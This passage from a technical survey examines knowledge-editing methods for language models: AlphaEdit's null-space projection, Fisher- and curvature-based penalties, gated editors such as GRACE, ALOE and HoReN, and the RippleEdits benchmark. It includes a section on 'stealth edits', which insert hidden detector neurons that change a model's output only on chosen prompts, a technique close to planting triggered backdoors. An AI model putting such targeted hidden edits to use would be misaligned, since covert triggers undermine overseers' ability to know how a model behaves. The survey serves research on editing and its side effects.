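where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps the weight change small, and the third protects facts that earlier edits put in. Both turn out to matter more than the projector.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. Efficacy was 99 percent, compared with 66 percent for MEMIT. They also reported that scores on six general language tasks held steady through 3,000 edits.

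### What the proof covers

The proof covers only the keys in the sample and weighted sums of them. The edit may change the output for any other key, and a sample of Wikipedia facts may miss keys that matter in, say, computer code.

The proof also covers one layer at a time, while AlphaEdit changes five layers of Llama3-8B. If a text contains even one token with an unprotected key, the first edited layer changes that token's value, and attention carries the change to later tokens. The later tokens' keys in the next edited layer may then differ from the keys in the sample.

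Processing an update further can also remove the protection. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, studied institutions that edit copies of the same model and send the updates to a server that merges them. One existing merging rule multiplies each update $\Delta P$ by a weight matrix $M$, and $\Delta PMK_0$ need not be zero even when $PK_0$ is. They tested this on GPT-2 XL with 5,000 edits split ten ways. The part of the merged update outside the null space had up to 14 percent of the norm of the whole update. Specificity was 60.2 percent, compared with 64.4 percent when one party made all the edits. Plain averaging keeps the protection, because multiplying an update by a number doesn't change its direction.

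### The exact null space is usually empty

A more basic problem is that there is usually no null space to project onto. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that $K_0K_0^T$ typically has full rank, which means the sampled keys span the space. In that case, an exact projector would block every edit.

In practice, AlphaEdit therefore treats small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues give a cutoff of 0.01, while Liu and colleagues cite 0.02. With a cutoff $\tau$, the equality in the proof becomes an upper limit. Let $u_j$ be the directions that $P$ keeps and $\sigma_j$ their eigenvalues. The total squared change in the protected values is

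$$\|\Delta PK_0\|^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j\|\Delta u_j\|^2 \le \tau\,\|\Delta P\|^2.$$

The limit grows with the size of the weight change, so a small cutoff is not enough if the edits become large.

AlphaEdit also treats all the directions it keeps alike, although the protected keys have much smaller components along some than others. MEMIT's penalty instead weights each direction by its eigenvalue. Suppose $K_0K_0^T$ has eigenvalues 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 along three axes, and the edited key is $(1,1,1)$. The table compares three updates that all make the full edit. The last column gives the square root of the summed squared changes in the protected values, as a fraction of the edit's size.

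| Update | Row of the update | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible weight change | $(0.33, 0.33, 0.33)$ | 0.34 |
| AlphaEdit's projector, cutoff 0.02 | $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.050 |
| The direction MEMIT uses | $(0.0001, 0.0099, 0.99)$ | 0.010 |

The projector cuts the disturbance by a factor of almost seven, but MEMIT's direction cuts it by a further factor of five. For a single edit, MEMIT's update points in the same direction as ROME's, which is chosen to minimize this disturbance. A projector with a nonzero cutoff can therefore at best equal MEMIT, whatever the eigenvalues.

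Liu and colleagues measured the total change in the protected values during 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B. Under AlphaEdit, the change was never zero and kept growing, with or without the term for earlier edits. It often exceeded the change under MEMIT, which has no projector.

### Which part of AlphaEdit does the work?

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the projector was nearly equal to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. In the layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct they plotted, only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the default cutoff. This is consistent with full rank, since most of the eigenvalues are tiny but not zero. Restricting edits to directions with eigenvalues of exactly zero would therefore leave no room for them, while restricting them to directions below the cutoff rules out almost nothing.

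They then switched off only the projector. Efficacy, generalization and specificity barely changed in most of the settings they tried. The weight on $\|\Delta P\|^2$ had a much larger effect. With a weight of $10^{-5}$, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. At weights of $10^{-3}$ or more, the updates stayed bounded.

Above that level, the exact weight made little difference. For weights between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1.6 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.4 on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. AlphaEdit seems to need only enough regularization to stop its updates from growing out of control.

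Lowering the cutoff makes the projector stricter, which raised specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization. Much of the edited keys lies in the same directions as the protected keys, so removing those directions leaves the update less to act on. The distance threshold in SAKE also involves a tradeoff between protecting other inputs and making the edit work.

These tests used 1,000 edits in batches of 100. They are good evidence that the projector doesn't explain AlphaEdit's results at that scale, but they don't rule out that it helps in longer runs or when computed differently.

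### What happens after thousands of edits?

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the released code. On Llama3-8B, 2,000 CounterFact edits lowered specificity from 89.5 to 69.0 percent. The original paper reports nearly the same drop, to 67.9 percent. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset whose locality questions are less closely related to the edits, specificity rose from 31.9 to 32.9 percent.

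They also extended the runs from 3,000 edits to 10,000. Each cell below gives efficacy and then specificity on CounterFact, in percent.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |

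Both scores depend on which of two objects is more probable, so a model with no preference would score about 50. By that standard, all four models had lost both the edits and the neighboring facts at 5,000 edits. That number is at best a rough limit, because GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is an artifact of the evaluation.

Llama3-8B also got worse on other tests. Its F1 score on BoolQ, a set of yes-no reading questions, began above 0.8, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, declined more gradually. Its score on XSTest, a test of whether a model refuses unsafe requests while answering harmless ones that sound similar, held until about 5,000 edits and then fell steeply. GPT-J's scores changed less, though they also started lower.

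Even the first 3,000 edits may do more harm than the original tests showed. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to make 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's score fell from 69.5 to 47.4 on MMLU, from 73.5 to 37.5 on the math problems of GSM8K, and from 69.3 to 32.9 on the instruction-following test IFEval. Edits from another dataset, WikiBigEdit, caused smaller losses, but the MMLU score still fell to 58.5.

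Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models produced incoherent text, a problem that the probability-based editing scores did not reveal. They suspected a fault in the released text-generation code. Replacing that code seemed to fix the output of the unedited models but not the edited ones, and they could not determine whether the cause was the editing or another software problem.

The method also worked poorly on some other models. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was 49 percent on Phi-3 and 45 percent on Gemma-2. Gemma-2's specificity still fell from 86 to 55 percent. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma-2's normalization step after the MLP block invalidates the assumptions behind the projection. That step might stop an edit from taking effect, but it can't invalidate the preservation proof, because normalizing an unchanged value gives an unchanged result.

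### Taking earlier edits into account

The term $\|\Delta PK_p\|^2$ is meant to protect earlier edits, but it also helps preserve general abilities. In one test by Liu and colleagues, Llama3-8B had an efficacy of zero and an MMLU score of 10 after 2,000 CounterFact edits without such a term. With the term, efficacy was 95.6 and the MMLU score was 59.8.

In their explanation, each new update avoids directions that earlier edits used, so fewer updates reinforce one another. They prove that the accumulated weight change then has a smaller norm than it would without the term. The theorem assumes that no two updates work against each other, meaning that no pair has a negative inner product. It compares the sizes of two weight changes and gives no bound on how far any output moves. It still matters for side effects, because the most that can leak through an approximate projector is proportional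 to the size of the weight change.

The assumption is reasonable when each edit has its own subject and uses the key at the subject's last token. It is doubtful when several edits share a subject or use the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". With last-token edits to Llama3-8B, efficacy was only 54.7 percent after 300 edits, even with the history term, and the model had collapsed by 2,000 edits.

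BetaEdit, a repair proposed by Liu and colleagues, puts MEMIT's penalty on changes to $K_0$ back into AlphaEdit's objective. It also recomputes the projector periodically, for example every 1,000 edits, to include the keys of earlier edits. In tests on Llama3-8B-Instruct with CounterFact edits made one at a time, AlphaEdit's efficacy was zero after 5,000 edits, while MEMIT's was 87 percent and BetaEdit's was 89 percent. After 10,000 edits, only BetaEdit still worked, with an efficacy of 73 percent. Removing either of its two additions brought efficacy to zero by 5,000 edits, so a projector that takes past edits into account can matter in long runs. On GPT-J, removing either one made less than a point of difference at 5,000 edits.

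BetaEdit does not restore exact preservation. Liu and colleagues use a stricter specificity score than usual, which requires the correct answer to be the most probable one. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, this score fell from 21.8 percent before editing to 10.2 percent after 10,000 edits.

### How a weight change translates into KL divergence

MEMIT and AlphaEdit are both designed to preserve the outputs of one layer. Another approach estimates how much a weight change alters the model's predictions. Let $u$ be the entries of $\Delta$ written as one vector, and let $D(u)$ be the KL divergence from the original predictions to the edited ones, averaged over some reference texts. Mitchell and colleagues used this same quantity to define locality.

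When $u = 0$, the two models are identical and $D = 0$. The gradient at that point is also zero. For one text, it is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y) = -\sum_y \nabla p(y) = -\nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. The leading term is therefore quadratic:

$$D(u) \approx \tfrac12\,u^TFu, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)^T\right].$$

The matrix $F$ is the *Fisher information*, averaged over reference texts and over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. It is large in directions where a small weight change strongly affects those predictions. Because the formula is quadratic, doubling a small weight change roughly quadruples the divergence.

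Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and answers "yes" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, so that $F = p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, $F$ is 0.25, and raising $w$ by 0.2 produces a divergence of about 0.005. At $p = 0.99$, the same change produces a divergence of about 0.0002. The approximation is less accurate for large changes. Raising $w$ by 2 from $p = 0.5$ gives an estimate of 0.5, while the true divergence is 0.43.

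FisherEdit uses this result to decide which weights to protect. Yang and colleagues drop the projector and replace AlphaEdit's size penalty with

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2,$$

so changing a sensitive weight costs more than changing an insensitive one. They estimate $F_{ij}$ once, as the average squared gradient for weight $W_{ij}$ over 1,000 MMLU questions.

The penalty only roughly approximates the divergence. The full Fisher matrix for one down-projection in Llama 3 8B would have more than three quadrillion entries, so FisherEdit keeps only the diagonal, which ignores the combined effect of changing two weights together. It also computes the gradients for the dataset's correct answers, although the derivation requires tokens sampled from the model's predictions. The formula is also meant for small changes, and a thousand edits may add up to a large one. The penalty controls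 an estimate of the average divergence on text like the reference set, but doesn't guarantee that the divergence will be small on any single input.

FisherEdit's measured gains over AlphaEdit are mostly small. Over three runs of 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, specificity averaged 73.9 percent with FisherEdit and 73.8 percent with AlphaEdit, while generalization was 2.5 points higher with FisherEdit. Locality improved most clearly for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on the ripple-effect benchmark of Cohen and colleagues, where specificity rose from 33 to 42 percent. The choice of weights to protect seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues gave every weight the same importance, specificity on CounterFact fell from 75.7 to 72.2 percent in a single-run comparison.

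### Projecting by curvature instead of activity

CrispEdit combines a projector with the same kind of sensitivity measure. Ikram and colleagues measure the loss on reference text that represents the abilities to preserve, and allow weight changes only in directions where that loss has low curvature. They subtract the linear part of the change in loss, which leaves a Bregman divergence, so that they don't have to assume training brought the model to a minimum of the loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss, this divergence is exactly the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions, and its curvature matrix is the Fisher matrix.

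To make the calculation feasible, they use an approximation called K-FAC, which gives

$$D \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\left(S\,\Delta A\,\Delta^T\right).$$

$A$ is the average of $kk^T$ over the reference keys. $S$ is the corresponding average for gradients at the layer's output, so it shows which changes in the values affect the predictions. If $S$ were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to the squared change in the values, which is what MEMIT penalizes. Including $S$ lets CrispEdit use a direction that many keys occupy, as long as the resulting change in the values has little effect on the predictions.

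Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's exact null space lies inside the null space of this curvature matrix, because an edit that leaves a layer's outputs unchanged on all the reference texts can't change the predictions on those texts. The curvature condition therefore leaves at least as much room for edits, and can leave more. But the theorem covers only exact null spaces, and CrispEdit also uses an approximate one. It excludes the directions of highest curvature, which together account for a chosen share of the total, and allows edits in the rest. The allowed directions still have some curvature, so this version preserves behavior only approximately and on average, for changes small enough for the quadratic formula to hold.

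In practice, CrispEdit preserved benchmark scores much better than AlphaEdit. After 3,000 CounterFact edits with CrispEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score fell from 69.5 to 69.3, its GSM8K score rose from 73.5 to 76.5, and its score on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, fell from 58.0 to 54.0. When prompts framed the edited fact as a question-answering task, models edited with CrispEdit gave the new answer 79 percent of the time, and those edited with AlphaEdit 75 percent. Without that framing, the rates were 38 percent for CrispEdit and 51 percent for AlphaEdit, so CrispEdit may preserve scores better partly because its edits take effect in fewer contexts.

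## Can a change be switched on only for chosen inputs?

A change controlled by a *gate* can leave the model's behavior on all other inputs unchanged, even when the keys span the space and a weight edit can't. A gate computes a number from the input, and the change takes effect only when that number is above zero. Wherever the gate returns exactly zero, the edited model performs the same calculation as the original, so the outputs are equal even on texts that nobody has tested. We still need to know which inputs open the gate.

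### A repair that fades to zero

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) describes a gate of this kind for small networks of ReLU units. Such a network divides its possible inputs into *linear regions*. Within each region, the same units are active and the output is a linear function of the input. The method, REASSURE, finds the region that contains a faulty input and adds a second network, which corrects the output in that region and whose own output fades to zero outside it.

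Their example is a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+2x_2-1) + \mathrm{relu}(2x_1-x_2).$$

The output must stay between 0 and 2, but at $(0.9, 0.9)$ it is 2.6. Both units are active there, so the faulty region is the part of the square where $x_1+2x_2-1$ and $2x_1-x_2$ are both at least zero. The correction is $p = -x_1/2 - x_2/2$, which lowers the output at $(0.9, 0.9)$ to 1.7.

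To confine the correction to the region, REASSURE uses a *support network* $g$. Four inequalities bound the region: the two above, $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$. For each one, let $t$ be the amount by which the input satisfies it (negative if it doesn't), and compute

$$r(t) = \mathrm{relu}(10t+1) - \mathrm{relu}(10t).$$

This is 1 if the input satisfies the inequality and 0 if it misses by 0.1 or more, with a slope of 10 in between. The support is $g = \mathrm{relu}(r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4-3)$, and the repaired network is

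$$\hat f = f + \mathrm{relu}(p+g-1) - \mathrm{relu}(-p+g-1).$$

If $g = 1$, the last two terms add up to $p$. If $g = 0$, both are zero, because $p$ is never larger than 1 in size.

| Input | Position | $g$ | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | inside, faulty | 1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | inside, already acceptable | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| (0.33, 0.33) | just outside | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
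| (0.2, 0.2) | further outside | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The point $(0.33, 0.33)$ violates the first inequality by only 0.01, so $g$ is 0.9 and most of the correction still applies. The correction fades out over a narrow margin outside the region to keep the function continuous. The output at $(0.6, 0.6)$ was already correct, but it changes because the patch covers the whole region.

The patch printed in the paper is also flawed, because it keeps outputs below 2 but pushes some below 0. At $(0.25, 0.4)$, in the same region, the output goes from 0.15 to −0.175. The patch $\frac14 - \frac54x_1$ keeps outputs within both limits, and its largest change within the region is also 1. REASSURE normally finds the patch by solving an optimization problem that includes both limits, so this looks like an error in the example, not in the method.

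Both parts of Fu and Li's locality theorem require a sufficiently steep slope. Under the first part, outputs stay exactly the same in every linear region that doesn't touch the repaired one. Under the second, outputs in a region that does touch it may change slightly, but they still meet the specification if they did before. In the example, all four regions meet at $(0.2, 0.4)$, so the first part applies to none of them. The output at $(0.2, 0.2)$ is still exactly unchanged, because that point fails to satisfy an inequality by 0.4, which makes $g$ zero.

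REASSURE was tested on 100 images that a classifier of handwritten digits had misclassified. Averaged over the training and test data, the largest change in any of the classifier's outputs was 0.001 with REASSURE and 0.24 with fine-tuning. But the networks that REASSURE adds can make a model much larger. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network with about 3,000 parameters, each repaired region needed an average of 66 new parameters, so repairing all 87 faulty regions would nearly triple the network's size.

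Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, guarantee that their method corrects the chosen inputs with the smallest possible weight change in one layer, but not that outputs for other inputs stay the same. They use a network with one input and three linear regions to show why weights are hard to repair. Doubling one weight changes the slope in the last region and also moves that region's boundary from 1 to 0.5. They therefore split the network into two copies, one that determines which units are active and one that computes the values, and change only the second. Fu and Li report that in the collision-avoidance network, this method made up to 8 percent of 79 previously correct regions incorrect, while REASSURE made none incorrect.

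### Why linear regions don't match meanings in text

REASSURE's guarantee doesn't apply to unmodified language models because they have no linear regions. Llama models use the SiLU activation function and GPT models use GELU, both of which are curved, and attention and normalization are not piecewise linear either.

A language model built entirely from ReLU units would have linear regions, but they would not group inputs by meaning, as an edit requires. A linear region groups inputs that activate the same units in every layer. Two wordings of one question contain different tokens, so they are likely to activate different units somewhere and fall in different regions. A patch to one region could therefore cover infinitely many input vectors but only one actual sentence.

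Repairing a later layer gets closer to this, because inputs with similar content tend to have similar internal vectors. Fu and Li tried it on an image classifier, starting the patch at the third-from-last hidden layer. They point out that the guarantee then applies to the internal vectors, not the inputs. Two very different images can produce vectors in the same region, and the patch will then change the outputs for both. After 50 repairs, accuracy fell from 83.1 to 81.3 percent.

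### Gates in language models

GRACE attaches a lookup table to one layer of a language model. For each edit, the table holds a key (the layer's vector for the edited prompt), a new output vector and a radius. If a later input produces a vector within the radius of the key, the layer returns the new output. Otherwise the model runs as before. MELO uses the same kind of lookup but switches on a small set of extra weights, as Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues explain in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2025).

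Other editing methods put the gate elsewhere. Transformer-Patcher adds neurons to the last MLP block that respond to the inputs needing correction. SERAC comes from the 2022 paper in which Mitchell and colleagues defined the scope of an edit. It uses a separate classifier to compare each input with the stored edits, and sends inputs that are in scope to a second model. WISE keeps the original weights alongside a second set that contains the edits, and a router chooses between them.

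Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, build the gate into a single down-projection. For an incoming key $h$, the edited matrix returns

$$F(h) = Wh + \sum_i g_i(h)\,u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the change for edit $i$ and $g_i$ is its gate. An ordinary sigmoid gate never quite reaches zero, so every edit would leak slightly into every input. ALOE subtracts 0.001 from the sigmoid and replaces negative results with zero, which makes a closed gate exactly zero. Because attention carries any change to later tokens, exact equality still requires every gate to stay closed at every token of the text.

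The guarantee also depends on the software matching its design. INLAY, the editor tested in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, leaves the model's weights unchanged and raises the scores of the stored answer's tokens when its gate opens. When the gate is closed, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the original model's. An audit found that the code used to generate text had skipped two of the gate's three checks, so the tests had run with a weaker gate than intended. Correcting this changed the results on one benchmark by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

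### How often does a gate open by mistake?

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, prove a limit on false activations. Each of their corrective edits targets a single prompt that the model answers wrongly. The method scales internal vectors to unit length and adds a detector neuron that responds only if the cosine similarity between a prompt's vector and the stored one exceeds $1-\theta$. At their setting of $\theta = 0.005$, the two vectors must be within 5.7 degrees of each other for the neuron to respond.

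For a detector of this form, the limit follows from a short argument. Let $q$ be the probability that a random prompt activates the detector. Two independent random prompts both activate it with probability $q^2$. If both are within 5.7 degrees of the stored vector, they are within 11.5 degrees of each other. So $q^2$ can't exceed the probability that two random prompts are that close. Sutton and colleagues write this probability as $2^{-(1+n)}$ and call $n$ the *intrinsic dimension* of the vectors. Taking the square root gives

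$$P(\text{false activation}) \le 2^{-(1+n)/2}.$$

The intrinsic dimension can be far lower than the number of entries in the vectors. At layer 18 of GPT-J, the estimated intrinsic dimension is 16.7 in the representation designed for editing and 13.9 in the one GRACE uses. These estimates give limits of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 175, respectively.

With an intrinsic dimension of $n = 20$, the limit for one edit is about 1 in 1,450. This guarantee is useful for a single correction but not for thousands. With 4,000 detectors, the chance that at least one responds is at most the sum of their individual limits, which is 2.8. Since no probability can exceed 1, that sum guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 1 percent would take an intrinsic dimension of about 36.

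Measured false activations are much rarer than the summed limit allows. Sutton and colleagues added 10,000 corrections at once and tested the models on 10,877 other CounterFact prompts. 0.08 percent of these prompts activated a detector in Llama 3 8B, and 0.02 percent did in GPT-J. None of the Wikipedia texts they tried activated a detector in either model.

These results are for prompts drawn at random from a collection, so they don't show what happens on a prompt chosen because it resembles an edited one. They also depend on an extremely narrow gate. With $\theta = 0.05$, which widens the angle to about 18 degrees, the theoretical limit for a single edit was roughly 10 percent or more in most layers. Sutton and colleagues did not measure whether their edits carried over to paraphrases, because each edit was meant for only one prompt.

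To make room for a detector, one version of the method overwrites the existing neuron with the smallest incoming weights. Removing that neuron affects every input that used it, even if the new detector doesn't respond. In GPT-J, accuracy on a small science exam fell from 48.90 to 48.44 percent after each of three edits. It fell by the same amount when the researchers set the neuron to zero without adding an edit, so the loss came from the removal. Scores on three other short tests did not change. Inserting the detectors as a new block avoids the problem.

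### Narrow gates and wide gates

If an unrelated prompt is closer to a stored key than a paraphrase is, any radius that includes the paraphrase also includes the unrelated prompt, so no radius gives the right result for both.

With a very small radius, GRACE does little more than memorize the exact wording of each edit. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, used it to make 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B. The edited model gave the new answer to 99 percent of the original questions and did not change its answers to unrelated questions, but it answered only 5 percent of the paraphrases correctly.

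*BalancEdit* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both kinds of failure with a model that answers questions about images. The edit is meant to make the model identify HP computers as Lenovo. After editing with GRACE, the model gives the new answer for the original photograph but not for another photograph of an HP computer. After editing with MEND, it answers "lenovo" for both, but also for a Dell computer and a completely black image.

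BalancEdit argues that one radius can't suit every edit, because a new name for a particular cat should affect fewer images than a new name for a breed. It therefore sets each edit's radius between the distance to a rephrased question and the distance to a black image paired with the original question. This handled all four images in the example correctly. But a black image is easy to exclude, and its distance is little help in separating Dell computers from other things.

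To vary the threshold, Rizwan and colleagues set each edit's radius to the largest distance among its training paraphrases plus a margin, and tried margins over a twentyfold range. As with SAKE's threshold, larger margins improved generalization but lowered locality, which was nearly perfect at the smallest margins. The same tradeoff appears in chat assistants that retrieve stored facts about a user. In *PersistBench* (2026), a stricter similarity threshold let fewer irrelevant memories into the conversation, but the assistant also failed more often on tasks where a memory would have helped.

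The best threshold can also take into account the distance to more than one key. INLAY can require the closest stored edit to be closer than the second closest by a set margin. In GPT-2 XL with 400 edits, increasing that margin from 0 to 0.15 raised locality from 57 to 100 percent and the overall score, which also counts successful edits, from 0.72 to nearly 1.

### Shared words and shared meaning

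The distances are often misleading because a model's internal vectors reflect wording as well as meaning. In one example from Rizwan and colleagues, the edited prompt is "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" can be closer to it than "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", even though only the latter is about the edited fact.

To find out how common this is, they took 500 CounterFact edits, each with one paraphrase and one unrelated prompt that shared many of its words. In the second layer, the unrelated prompt was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was in 46 percent of cases in T5-small, 11 percent in Llama-2-7b and 10 percent in GPT-2 XL. The problem generally grew worse toward the middle layers.

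Their remedy, PENME, is a small network trained to map the vectors into a new space where paraphrases are closer to their edit and unrelated prompts are farther away. On test examples, the share of misleading cases fell to 6.4 percent in T5-small, 2.8 percent in GPT-2 XL and zero in Llama-2-7b. Some overlap remained when they compared distances across different edits. In Llama-2-7b, the average distance was 0.25 for paraphrases and 1.38 for unrelated prompts, but the farthest paraphrase was at 1.59 and the nearest unrelated prompt at 0.62.

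The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL after 2,000 CounterFact edits and 1,000 ZsRE edits. Each cell shows generalization, then locality, in percent.

| Editor | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.3 / 99.6 | 1.0 / 100 |
| MELO | 2.0 / 100 | 100 / 0.4 |
| SERAC | 40.8 / 66.9 | 81.1 / 0.3 |
| PENME | 87.5 / 84.7 | 94.0 / 95.7 |

MELO failed in opposite ways on the two datasets, which suggests that its gate was too narrow for one and too wide for the other. PENME did much better, partly because the researchers counted a paraphrase as correct if the gate selected the right edit. Once the gate selected an edit, PENME returned the answer stored with it.

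PENME also works less well on kinds of prompts it wasn't trained on. When the researchers trained the mapping on 2,000 other CounterFact edits and then froze it, locality in Llama-2-7b stayed at 87 percent on new CounterFact edits. On ZsRE it was 72 percent, compared with 99 percent for a mapping trained on that dataset.

A gate can also depend on wording by design. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores its changes in a memory that the model looks up by short sequences of words, so an edit reaches any sentence that contains one of its sequences. This helps the edit reach paraphrases, but it can also reach prompts about other facts that share a sequence. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, 92 percent of the neighboring prompts whose answers had changed from right to wrong had activated an updated entry.

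### Gated editors in 2026

Several newer methods try to recognize more paraphrases without also matching unrelated prompts. HoReN starts from GRACE's lookup table but compares vectors by direction, ignoring length. Before looking for a match, it moves the new prompt's vector part of the way toward a weighted average of the stored keys, in which the most similar keys count most. A paraphrase that strongly resembles one key moves toward it, while an unrelated prompt should move very little. Fang, Xie and Ran take only one step because repeating it would eventually pull unrelated prompts toward the stored keys too.

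In the test on Llama-3.1-8B where GRACE recognized 5 percent of paraphrases, HoReN answered 93 percent of them correctly with 99 percent locality. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 90 and 98 percent. After 50,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, all three scores were still above 89 percent.

But ZsRE is an easy test for a gate, because its locality questions come from a different dataset. Rizwan and colleagues measured word overlap with the edited prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. In ZsRE, the overlap was 0.32 for paraphrases and 0.08 for unrelated prompts, so even crude word matching could separate many of them. In CounterFact, the values were 0.31 and 0.29.

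Recent gated editors still miss many paraphrases on tests that include CounterFact. Li and colleagues trained ALOE's gates on paraphrases and on questions about the same subject that the edit shouldn't affect. Across three datasets and three models with seven or eight billion parameters, locality was 98 to 100 percent, but generalization was 22 to 47 percent. AlphaEdit, which has no gate, reached 81 percent generalization on CounterFact in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its locality was 33 percent. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) reports high locality and about 63 percent accuracy on CounterFact paraphrases for an editor that routes inputs between two small sets of added weights.

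In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ALOE's gates opened to an average of 0.86 for the original requests but only 0.057 for rephrasings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most rephrasings never activated the edit. The internal vectors for out-of-scope prompts changed by 11.5 percent on average, but the median change was zero, so at least half of these prompts were unaffected while the vectors for some others changed a great deal. A weight edit tends to disturb many inputs slightly, whereas a gate that opens by mistake can apply the whole edit to the wrong input.

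Gates can also interfere with one another as edits accumulate. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* reports that WISE scored above 99 percent for both generalization and locality on ZsRE in tests of single edits to Qwen2.5-7B. Fang, Xie and Ran tested WISE on the instruction-tuned version of that model, leaving each edit in place as they added more. After 100 edits, generalization was 87 percent and locality was 100 percent. After 1,000 edits, generalization had fallen to 58 percent and locality to 60 percent.

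The hardest inputs for a gate are questions about a different fact concerning the edited subject. In one test, INLAY's gate opened on 97 percent of such questions, and checking whether the question concerned the right relation reduced this only to 67 percent. Some standard benchmarks cannot reveal this problem. INLAY tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three editing datasets, and declining to apply an edit was never the only correct choice, because every question asked for an edited answer. When INLAY deleted the relevant edit from memory for about half of the questions, declining became the only correct choice for 52 of them.

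## Which other answers ought to change when one fact is edited?

An edit that changed only one answer would make a model contradict itself. Suppose an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria, an example from Qin, Zhang and colleagues' *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024). If the model still named Washington as the capital of his country of citizenship, that answer would be wrong even though the edit had no side effects.

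*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual description of scope, which covers only inputs that are equivalent to the edit or unrelated to it. This leaves out the question about the capital, which is neither.

### Ten questions about one edit

| Question | Before | After | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of which country is Leonardo Wilhelm DiCaprio a citizen? | United States | Syria | Yes |
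| What is the capital of the country he is a citizen of? | Washington | Damascus | Yes |
| Of which country is the actor who played Jack in *Titanic* a citizen? | United States | Syria | Yes |
| In what year was he born? | 1974 | 1974 | No |
| Who is his mother? | Irmelin Indenbirken | Irmelin Indenbirken | No |
| What is the capital of Syria? | Damascus | Damascus | No |
| Is he a citizen of the United States? | Yes | No, or yes if he holds both citizenships | Disputed |
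| In which country was he born? | United States | United States or Syria | Disputed |
| What is his main language? | English | English or Arabic | Disputed |
| In which country does he live? | United States | United States or Syria | Disputed |

When an edit makes DiCaprio Syrian, the answers that must change are those that follow from the edit and undisputed facts, such as Damascus being the capital of Syria. The disputed answers depend on how he became Syrian. Qin and colleagues count Arabic as the correct answer when asked which language he speaks, which makes sense if he grew up in Syria. If he received a Syrian passport last year, he presumably still speaks English. An editing method usually gets only a prompt and a new answer, with no information about how he became Syrian.

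### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues use the term *ripple effects* for the further changes that an edit implies. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests six things, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is also Nicholas Carminowe's sibling |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
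| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The facts came from Wikidata, a public database. The researchers wrote question templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations. They collected 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects, and replaced the true answers in the last two groups with false ones. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions, all within two steps of the edited fact. The scores include only edits that worked and only questions the model could answer before the edit.

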